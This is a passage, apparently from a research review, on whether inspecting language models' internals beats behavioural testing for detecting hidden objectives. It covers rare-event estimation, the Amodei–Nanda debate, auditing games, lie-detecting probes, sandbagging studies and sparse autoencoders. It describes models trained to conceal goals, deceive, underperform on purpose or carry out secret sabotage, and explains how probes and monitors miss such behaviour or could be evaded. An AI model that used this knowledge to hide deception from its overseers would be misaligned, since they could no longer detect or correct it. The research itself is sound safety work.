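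One approach is importance sampling, in which a tester searches for inputs that cause the rare output, tests them more often than they occur in real use, and adjusts the measured failure rate to compensate. Suppose a model fails only on prompts containing a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million, and that it fails on a fifth of those. If the tester puts the phrase in half of the test prompts, the model fails on a tenth of them. The phrase is 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so the tester divides the failure rate by 500,000 and gets the correct rate of one in five million. Access to the model's weights helps with the search, because a researcher can use them to calculate how changing each input token would affect the output.

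In the other approach, activation extrapolation, the researcher records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output, without searching for an input that triggers it. One version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines the parts from different inputs. This would turn 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

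Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both beat random sampling. But importance sampling works only if the search finds a triggering input, which may be impossible. They illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 binary digits. If a model misbehaved only when those digits matched one particular string, nobody could find a trigger by searching. Someone who understood the computation could still estimate the probability of misbehaviour by treating the digits as random. A deceptive model might similarly wait for a sign that testing was over, and an estimate based on its internals might reveal the danger before it misbehaved.

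Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate rare events, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be. They also criticise Wu and Hilton for comparing the methods after adjusting each one's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

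Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be the last of nine stages, each reached by a tenth of the cases from the stage before. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target output, copies them and varies the copies. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in models with two. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because its errors were overestimates. Which method is better therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse for the developer.

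Other researchers use a model's internals to guide sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use internal representations to judge which partly written answers are heading towards a rare failure, and spend more of their sampling budget on those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks, with both small and modern large models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations to create an unsafe version of it, then sample answers from that version and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer to the same query. Both methods still get the final estimate by counting outputs, so a misleading internal signal would make the search less efficient but need not, in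 principle, bias the result.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a failure occurs over repeated answers to one query, while Wu and Hilton estimate how often it occurs over many different inputs. A developer needs both estimates, because a model may fail rarely on every prompt or always on a few. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* presents another method, Logit Path Extrapolation, for estimating rare behaviours in a model's outputs in a given scenario. The paper describes this as complementary to studying many prompts.

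The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks. *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a new focus on outperforming random sampling as a way to understand what a network will do. The work rests on the "matching sampling principle", which Hilton discussed in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. This principle is a conjecture that a method exploiting a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports methods that clearly beat random sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network, with random weights.

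Training gives a network most of the structure that matters for safety, so success on networks with random weights is only a first step. ARC says it is a long way from training leading models with these techniques. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director called the organisation's plan to detect misalignment through mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

Even a perfect estimator would require a description of the inputs the model will receive and a precise definition of failure. Developers have neither for something like sabotage. A low estimate also offers little protection against an adversary who learns which inputs trigger the failure.

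### The dispute between Amodei and Nanda

Amodei set out his case for interpretability in April 2025. Nanda replied in May, criticising the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, a view he had once held himself. He then acknowledged that this claim was stronger than anything Amodei had explicitly written. Amodei says in a footnote that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk. They disagree about how reliable interpretability can become.

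Amodei's first premise is that training could give a model an unintended ability to deceive and an unintended inclination to seek power. Nanda does not contest this. Amodei's second premise is that behaviour is unreliable evidence of deceit, because a deceptive model's behaviour can be part of the deceit. He compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers might reveal something, but nobody should rely on them. Nanda agrees that models can recognise tests and feign obedience, but he thinks that more inventive black-box methods, such as editing a model's chain of thought, might help a lot.

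The argument then holds that a model's thoughts are harder to fake than its words. Nanda calls this reasoning "simple and compelling" and grants that it may be true, but he argues that a capable model could learn to organise its computation so that particular tools can't read it. A probe reads one direction in the activations, so the model could evade it just by representing its deception in some other way.

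One reply in favour of inspection is that developers train released models extensively to sound friendly and honest, but do much less to shape how they compute. The models in research experiments have usually had less of this training, so questioning may work better on them than on commercial ones. If so, the experiments could underestimate the advantage of inspection. The reply is plausible, but it depends on developers not training against the internal readings.

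Nanda's main objection to the case for interpretability is that its supporters make an "isolated demand for rigor". They reject behavioural methods because a clever enough model could defeat them, but do not apply the same standard to their own tools. This objection is strong against relying on inspection alone, but weaker against the claim that inspection adds information, which Nanda accepts.

Amodei also treats the two kinds of evidence differently because a deceptive model chooses its words to mislead, but current models, as far as anyone knows, do not choose their activations in the same way. In the earlier example, Amodei would expect a probe's detection rate to stay near 70 per cent on models that can fool behavioural tests, while Nanda would worry that a very capable model could push it down to 20 per cent or lower. Neither essay offers a measurement that would settle how much worse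 the probe performs on such models.

They also differ over how much of a model researchers can learn to interpret. Amodei regards superposition, the mixing of many concepts in the same neurons, as an obstacle that sparse autoencoders have partly overcome. He is encouraged by work on circuits, groups of features that show the steps of a computation. For example, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can trace how "Dallas" activates "Texas", which leads to "Austin". He acknowledges that researchers have found only a few circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

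Nanda responds that the tools introduce errors of their own. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the original activations, and the difference, called the reconstruction error, is an unlabelled part of the computation. Researchers can also misread the features they do find, and they have no known correct answers to measure their progress against. He thinks that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules and special cases. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure.

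Amodei and Nanda disagree partly because they apply different standards. Amodei wants a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, and he stresses that every advance improves diagnosis. Nanda asks whether any method could make superintelligent systems safe with about 99.9 per cent reliability, and he doubts that current research will produce one. A scan that found 90 per cent of flaws would largely fulfil Amodei's hopes but fall far short of Nanda's standard. Nanda doesn't rule out a breakthrough, because he says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

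Researchers also have different priorities. Nanda thinks monitoring a model's chain of thought is an easier way to improve safety in the near term. Critics point out that future models may do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read. That would make tools for looking inside models more valuable, but would also strengthen the case for safeguards that limit what a model can do, regardless of its reasoning.

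Amodei believes interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that a model is dangerous, because a researcher might catch it forming a harmful plan. Nanda is also more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to rule misalignment out. Others doubt that readings of activations would persuade anyone who had not also seen the model misbehave. A good compromise is to treat the reading as a lead and use it to design a test where the model's behaviour would confirm the suspicion.

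Nanda's later essay on pragmatic interpretability continued this argument, favouring simple methods that help with practical problems over trying to understand a whole network. When Anthropic investigated the 2026 security breaches, it trusted the model's words more than readings of its activations, which is closer to Nanda's ranking of the evidence than to Amodei's. But that investigation used one tool on one kind of incident, and it does not show that Amodei has changed his view of what interpretability could become.

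### Why partial understanding cannot prove absence

Looking inside a model can reveal a deceptive mechanism, but inspectors who find none may have looked in the wrong place. Nanda asks whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model would be enough to rule one out.

A simple calculation gives an optimistic answer. Suppose that a deceptive mechanism is equally likely to lie anywhere in a model, and that inspectors would always recognise it. If they examine a share *c* of the computation and find nothing, then

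odds after inspection = odds before inspection × (1 − *c*)

A model that has passed the behavioural tests in the earlier example has a 4.8 per cent probability of having a hidden objective. Examining 30 per cent of the model would lower this to 3.4 per cent, and examining 90 per cent would lower it to 0.5 per cent. The inspectors would have to examine 98 per cent of the model to reach 0.1 per cent.

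In practice, they would begin with the parts that are easiest to understand, and a deceptive mechanism may not be there. If the mechanism has an even chance of being in the most obscure tenth of the model, examining the other nine-tenths lowers the probability only to 2.5 per cent. It's also unclear how to measure the share of a model that someone understands. An explanation might account for 99 per cent of the variation in a model's activations and still leave out a trigger that almost never operates, because such a trigger contributes almost nothing to that variation.

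One proposed way round this problem is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent of it, they could remove the other 0.1 per cent, along with any deceptive mechanism there. They would not have to prove that the original model had no such mechanism. The simplified model might still be capable enough for useful work, including further safety research.

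The proposal depends on a strict sense of "understand". A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction keeps the exact strength of every feature, and those numbers may carry information missing from the labels. Many parts that each look harmless could also cause harm together. Current explanations are too incomplete to try this on a leading model.

Doctors can reassure patients with an imperfect scan because they know from past cases how often it misses a disease. Amodei's comparison of interpretability with medical imaging holds only if interpretability methods have a similar record. Even with that record, a clear result would not prove that a mechanism is absent, and the error rate would apply only to mechanisms similar to those in the record.

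### What makes an interpretation trustworthy

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for accepting an interpretation as evidence. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the explanation still holds on new kinds of input. And it should be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in conditions they have not yet examined.

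They rate four families of methods against these standards. Besides sparse autoencoders and probes, they consider attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input, and concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts that experts defined in advance.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
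| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

These are Lee and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, and no method meets all three standards. Probes do best on reproducibility, which fits the practical preference for them, although a probe can give the same result every time and still have the wrong label.

Lee and colleagues use a model that translates English into Spanish to show how a neuron's label can be wrong. The English word "doctor" doesn't indicate gender, but the Spanish translation has to. Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the model to use the masculine form. If every doctor in their examples is a man and every man is a doctor, they can't tell whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model is biased. To find out which is right, the researchers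 need examples such as a female doctor or a male nurse.

Researchers can also switch the neuron off and see whether the translation changes. Such interventions have side effects, and Lee and colleagues note that several different features can appear to control the same behaviour. In such cases, the experiment shows that a feature has some influence on the behaviour, but not what the feature represents.

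Labels for internal features rest partly on behaviour, because people choose and check them by looking at the model's inputs and outputs. The examples used to train a deception probe are also labelled partly from behaviour, so if a model has fooled the people who label them, the probe will be trained on wrong labels.

Inspection is still useful despite this dependence, because researchers can check a probe on cases where the truth is clear and then apply it where behaviour is ambiguous. But a model with a well-concealed objective may differ from every case used in the check. Nobody has a collection of natural examples of such models, so researchers have to rely on model organisms, and the results apply to real hidden objectives only as far as the artificial ones resemble them.

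## Experiments that compare internal inspection with testing alone

Researchers usually measure what internal inspection adds with an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a flaw and conceal it, and a second team, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it. If some investigators can read the model's activations and others can only question it, the difference in their success is an estimate of the value of internal inspection. The estimate is fair only if both groups have the same models, the same time and similar skill. A good game also includes some models without a planted flaw, to check whether investigators find flaws or simply suspect every model.

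### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developer did not intend. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

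People can therefore uncover a model's hidden objective, but it is less clear how much inspecting the model's internals helped. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access to the internals from differences in skill, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

Access to training data can also confuse the comparison. This game inspired one of the methods that Sheshadri and colleagues use, in which a model learns its flaw from documents that describe it. An investigator who can search such documents may read about the flaw there, without interpreting any activations. If a team has both the documents and the model's internals, readers cannot tell from its success which of the two it needed.

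The game also provides little evidence about false alarms. Without sound models as decoys, a game can show whether investigators find a real flaw, but not how often they would report flaws in a sound model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) let the team that trained the models include such decoys, and contrast this with the earlier game.

### Separating internal evidence from good questioning

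Researchers can credit an internal tool with a discovery that they could also have made by asking the model a better question. Zhong and colleagues built their Pando benchmark to remove this elicitation confounder by controlling what each model says about itself.

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled facts, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, year and other details. Each copy learned a different rule that depended on one to four of the facts. A third of the copies also learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated facts, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

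Every investigator saw the same ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers. One language model proposed a rule from this evidence, and a second used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The comparison groups differed only in what else they received: nothing, the model's stated reason, or the output of one internal tool. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

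| Extra evidence | Truthful reasons | No trained reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the models gave truthful reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the reasons were missing or false, two tools improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points over using the ten answers alone. Both use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would alter the model's answer. One of them, relevance patching, refines the basic gradient method. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

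Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. Whether a fact belonged to the model's rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in the scores that relevance patching gave to facts, but at most 2 per cent for the scores based on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder scores reflected the contents of the prompt far more than the facts that determined the decision.

Internal inspection had less of an advantage when the investigator could do more testing. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when reasons were missing or false, and its lead shrank as the number of examples grew. One would expect this if good testing leaves less for internal inspection to add.

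Even the gain of 3 to 5 points may partly reflect weak reasoning by the investigator. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program built with the information that the rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on the facts. It sampled many trees that fitted the ten answers and predicted by a vote among them. Without any internal evidence, it was right 77.1 per cent of the time when the models had no trained reasons and 78.5 per cent when the reasons were false, close to the best internal tool's 78.7 per cent. The program had an unfair advantage, because a real auditor doesn't know what form a rule takes. But its success means that the ten answers contained information that the language model did not use.

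The setting is also very simple. The models are small, the facts have labels, and investigators can't choose their own questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. They also gave an AI agent about 25 hours to improve the best investigator. After 78 attempts, the agent raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7 to 82.7 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

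### Searching for an unknown flaw

Pando's investigators know that they are looking for a rule about ten facts, but a real auditor may have no idea what kind of flaw a model has. AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, is closer to that situation. Its 14 hidden behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on programming tests by writing in the expected answers.

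Sheshadri and colleagues taught each of the 14 behaviours to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total.

The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which would be impractical with human teams.

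With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent without reading the model's weights or activations. In all three, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. One tool removed the usual chat format and let the model continue raw text, another had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the third supplied the opening words of the model's reply. A tester limited to an ordinary chat window could not use these methods.

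Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped to find this behaviour, but having the models write the user's messages exposed it, because they often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training.

On the easier models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent with five internal tools. Success changed little on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, the internal tools lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on average.

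An internal tool can make an investigator less successful by producing false leads. When one tool steered the models towards honesty, they often admitted to misconduct they had never learned. The agent pursued these admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In other cases, the agent failed to use a good clue from the tool. On a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves.

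Sparse autoencoders clearly helped on one model, which opposed AI regulation. They raised the number of runs in which the agent succeeded from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, by showing features related to regulation and criticism of governments. But a tool that answers questions about activations raised the number to 14, and two of the methods that rely only on prompts raised it to 15.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the tools that read activations worked from 50 general prompts, while the best prompting tools wrote new prompts for each investigation. A flaw that appears only in discussions of a particular law may leave no trace in the activations for a general prompt, so the internal tools might have done better on the inputs that the helper model wrote. A more capable investigator might also have made better use of the internal tools' output.

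How the researchers trained the flawed models mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests one reason. In its experiment, an agent had 15 turns to find a planted bias, and each use of an internal tool took two of them. The agent's success without internal tools was strongly correlated (0.79) with how often the model put the bias into words. Scores on such tests therefore depend partly on how likely the model is to state its bias after training.

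Both approaches have done better in other experiments. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that black-box and white-box techniques both helped auditors uncover secrets in three families of models, including one with hidden knowledge of the user's gender.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that conceals dangerous skills during a test could persuade its developer to release it with too few safeguards. Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied this in December 2025. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify them. Each class of method had a different outcome:

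- **Transcripts and prompting:** these missed an underperforming model and cast suspicion on sound ones. The first team had defeated them by training its models to imitate a weaker model.
- **Probes:** these correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tasks, but harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, caused false alarms.
- **Further training:** a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it also improved some sound ones.

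The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models. Further training was the most effective method, and it requires no understanding of a model's activations, so access to weights can help an evaluator even when interpretability does not. With only five models and one investigating team, the experiment cannot provide reliable error rates for any of these methods.

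### Probes for lies

Probes have a narrower use than an auditor because their builders decide in advance what they should detect. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of responses from models prompted to be honest or dishonest. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones.

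Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at AISI in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent, so the probes missed about 27 per cent of deceptive responses instead of at most 4 per cent. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is a burden when lies are rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the corrected probes would raise about 14 false alarms for every lie they caught.

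A detection rate alone does not show what the activations add, because a monitor that reads only text might catch the same lies. Researchers need to compare a text-only monitor with one that also has internal evidence, as Parrack and colleagues (2025) did. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) lists their study among those in which probes did as well as text monitors or better, but describes the research as a whole as mixed.

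Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors: two probes, one that used the probabilities of the model's answers, and one in which another model read the chain of thought. All four worked fairly well when prompts told models to lie, and they generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers then fine-tuned 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One, for example, believed that the user was female but claimed not to know the user's gender.

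On these models, the better probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The other probe scored 0.50, the detector based on probabilities scored 0.52, and the model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82.

This result favours reading text, partly because of how Cooney and colleagues selected the models. They checked that each model held its secret belief by looking for the belief in its chain of thought, which gives an obvious advantage to a detector that reads the chain of thought. They conclude that today's detectors may contribute to an audit, but none can support a confident claim about what a model believes.

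Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results with more training data and larger probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. Their probes combine several layers of a network and many positions in the text, whereas earlier probes usually read one layer at one position.

The researchers tested the probes in simulated workplaces where an AI agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret harmful one. They measured performance by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best probes scored 0.987 in one set of workplaces and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The difference was larger when they limited false alarms to 1 per cent. On the largest Qwen model they tested, the share of steps flagged in runs where sabotage had begun was then 25 to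 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for the text monitor.

The text monitors had less information than the probes because they saw the agent's actions but not its instructions or reasoning. The agent was explicitly told to carry out the secret task, so its activations could contain traces of those instructions. A model that decided on sabotage by itself would have no such instructions for a probe to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning because they expect future models to do less of it in readable text. Their result therefore supports replacing chain-of-thought monitoring with probes if it stops working, but does not show that probes add much while it still works.

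False alarms also remain a problem. At a rate of 1 per cent per step, an honest agent that takes 100 steps will trigger one on average. But the probes need much less computation than a monitor that runs another large model, so a developer could use them to choose which steps to examine more closely.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on eight models that denied having a hidden goal, including seven from the AISI study. Internal inspection seems ideal for this case, because the same denial can be true from one model and false from another. On five models, the probes separated true denials from false ones with scores between 0.904 and 0.997. They scored lower on two models with secrets about the user's gender (0.81 and 0.83) and on one that underperformed at mathematics (0.63).

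A simpler method did about as well as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median score of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. It needs the model's output probabilities, but not its weights or activations. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the models carry information about their own lies, but little evidence that an auditor has to interpret activations to obtain it.

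Both methods also depend on testing the model in the right situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with everyone else. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, when the prompt identified the user as a business customer, but only 2 per cent of the same denials when it identified the user as someone on the free service. The researchers suggest that with free users the model may not, in a sense, believe that it has the goal. A developer who never tried a business-customer prompt would see nothing suspicious in either the behaviour or the probe readings.

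### The lack of agreed examples

To measure how well a deception detector works, researchers need cases where they know whether the model is deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that no one has enough convincing examples of strategic deception, the kind that matters most. They define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead is probably following an instinct.

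It is hard to tell which of these a language model resembles. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it may have learned a reflex and have no aim of misleading Alice. To find out, they would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the other person believes.

Many experiments get models to deceive by giving them a role, so it is also unclear whether a model is lying or acting. In one common test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write prompts like those in the test, its most common answers included AI safety researchers. If the model is acting, a probe that doesn't flag its false statements as deception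 may be right.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but honest. A researcher who labelled the claim as a lie would be training or scoring a probe on a mislabelled example.

Later studies use two of the partial solutions that Smith and colleagues discuss. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. This is easier to establish than an intention to deceive, but it ignores statements that are true but misleading. Cooney and colleagues use the chain of thought to confirm what a model believes. That makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the lies that developers would most need a probe to detect, those that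 never appear in the reasoning text.

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of existing models with planted secrets. They found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so a probe's failure on those models is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did poorly on the model that underperformed at mathematics, and they argued that the model probably did not believe it had the hidden goal. They supported this with other tests. In one, the probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 after they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation. Without such independent evidence, a researcher could explain away any probe's failure by saying that the model was not really lying.

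### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

Probes need labelled examples, so researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply features that worked better on unfamiliar inputs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

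*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reaches a similar conclusion in separate experiments. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. They also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers achieved similar results without them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers created artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

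Probes and sparse autoencoders both use activations, so these comparisons do not show whether internal inspection is better than testing. The comparisons also favour probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal a flaw nobody had thought of, as happened with the model that opposed AI regulation. But they gave little benefit overall in AuditBench, where the investigator did not know what the flaw was.

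Natural-language autoencoders are a newer alternative. One network describes an activation in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one such tool, using the second network as a stand-in for a human reader. The second network ranked the correct description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description with one false claim added, it ranked the correct one higher in only 60 per cent of 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

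The weakness follows from the training method, which rewards a description for being close enough to reconstruct the activation but never for ruling out similar, false descriptions. The paper is a draft about a single tool, and the tool's false claims were about the text of the conversation, so a reader could check them. An auditor would more often want to know about a model's plans, which can't be checked this way.

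### Planted flaws and natural ones

Nearly all these experiments use flaws that researchers planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unexpected behaviour that models already showed, mostly in response to real users' prompts. One model, Gemma, misdescribed the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. The program had two inputs named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest value the program could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

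Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for inspecting the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders, or models that answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models the researchers studied in most detail, and this held for agents from three companies.

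The tools influenced the agents' answers, but helped about as often as they misled. Their output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other. Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the relevant cases. The tools also had little room to help, because each proposed change already pointed to a possible cause and the models were not hiding anything. The researchers did not allow steering, since an agent that could alter the model might have obtained the answer directly.

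These results suggest that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. According to research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. If so, experiments with planted flaws exaggerate what internal tools can do.

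Other differences could make natural flaws easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in words. A model that developed its own plan might write about it in its chain of thought, or might be capable enough to keep it out. Planted lies can also be less genuine than natural ones, in which case a probe's failure to detect them would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a real liar.

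In these studies, the closest examples to natural lies are the false statements that models developed in China often make about politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes separated these statements from truthful ones with a score of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, another company's model produced the labels by reading the answers, so a well-informed reader could have detected the same falsehoods without seeing any activations. Repeating an official position is also very different from pursuing a hidden objective over many tasks.

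Researchers can therefore use planted flaws to compare tools under known conditions and to identify tools that fail even then. They cannot use them to estimate how often a tool would detect a hidden objective that arose naturally, because no study has a confirmed example of one. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study | What the models concealed | Testing or text alone | With internal evidence | Main confound |
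|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A reward-hacking objective | Part of the same overall count | Three of four teams succeeded across all types of access | Few teams, differences in skill and no sound decoys |
| Zhong and colleagues | A decision rule | 75.0% accuracy without trained reasons, 81.8% with truthful ones | 79.7% and 79.4% with the best tool | Simple rules, small models and incomplete use of the ten answers |
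| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours | 35.5% success with chat, up to 58.0% with better prompting | A gain of 6.7 points on the easiest models and a loss of about 3.5 to 4 on those with stronger concealment training | Activation readers used a fixed set of general prompts |
| Taylor and colleagues | Deliberate underperformance | Missed a flawed model and accused sound ones | Probes detected one flawed model but raised false alarms | One investigating team and very few models |
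| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Prompted deception | The headline figure covers only the probe | 73.2% detection at 1% false alarms, after correction | Models may have been playing a role |
| Cooney and colleagues | Beliefs instilled by fine-tuning | 0.82 balanced accuracy from the chain of thought | 0.65 with the better probe | Models selected for beliefs visible in their reasoning |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, sabotage | A secret task | AUROC of 0.977 and 0.976 | 0.987 and 0.980 | Text monitors saw no instructions or reasoning |
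| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | A goal the model denied | Median of 0.913 from the model's answer probabilities | Median of 0.908 with the probe | Included only lies that a reasoning monitor had flagged |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Nothing | Predictions from the conversation alone | No gain from any of three tools | Each question already suggested a cause |

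## Why a measure loses its independence when models are trained on it

Nobody had trained the models in those experiments to keep a probe's score low. A developer with a good probe has an obvious reason to try this, since a model that learns to keep the score low might also learn to avoid the fault the probe is meant to detect. The score will usually fall, but the developer can't tell from it whether the model has learned to avoid the fault or only to avoid detection.

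Suppose that the developer trains the model on

reward = task score − λ × detector score

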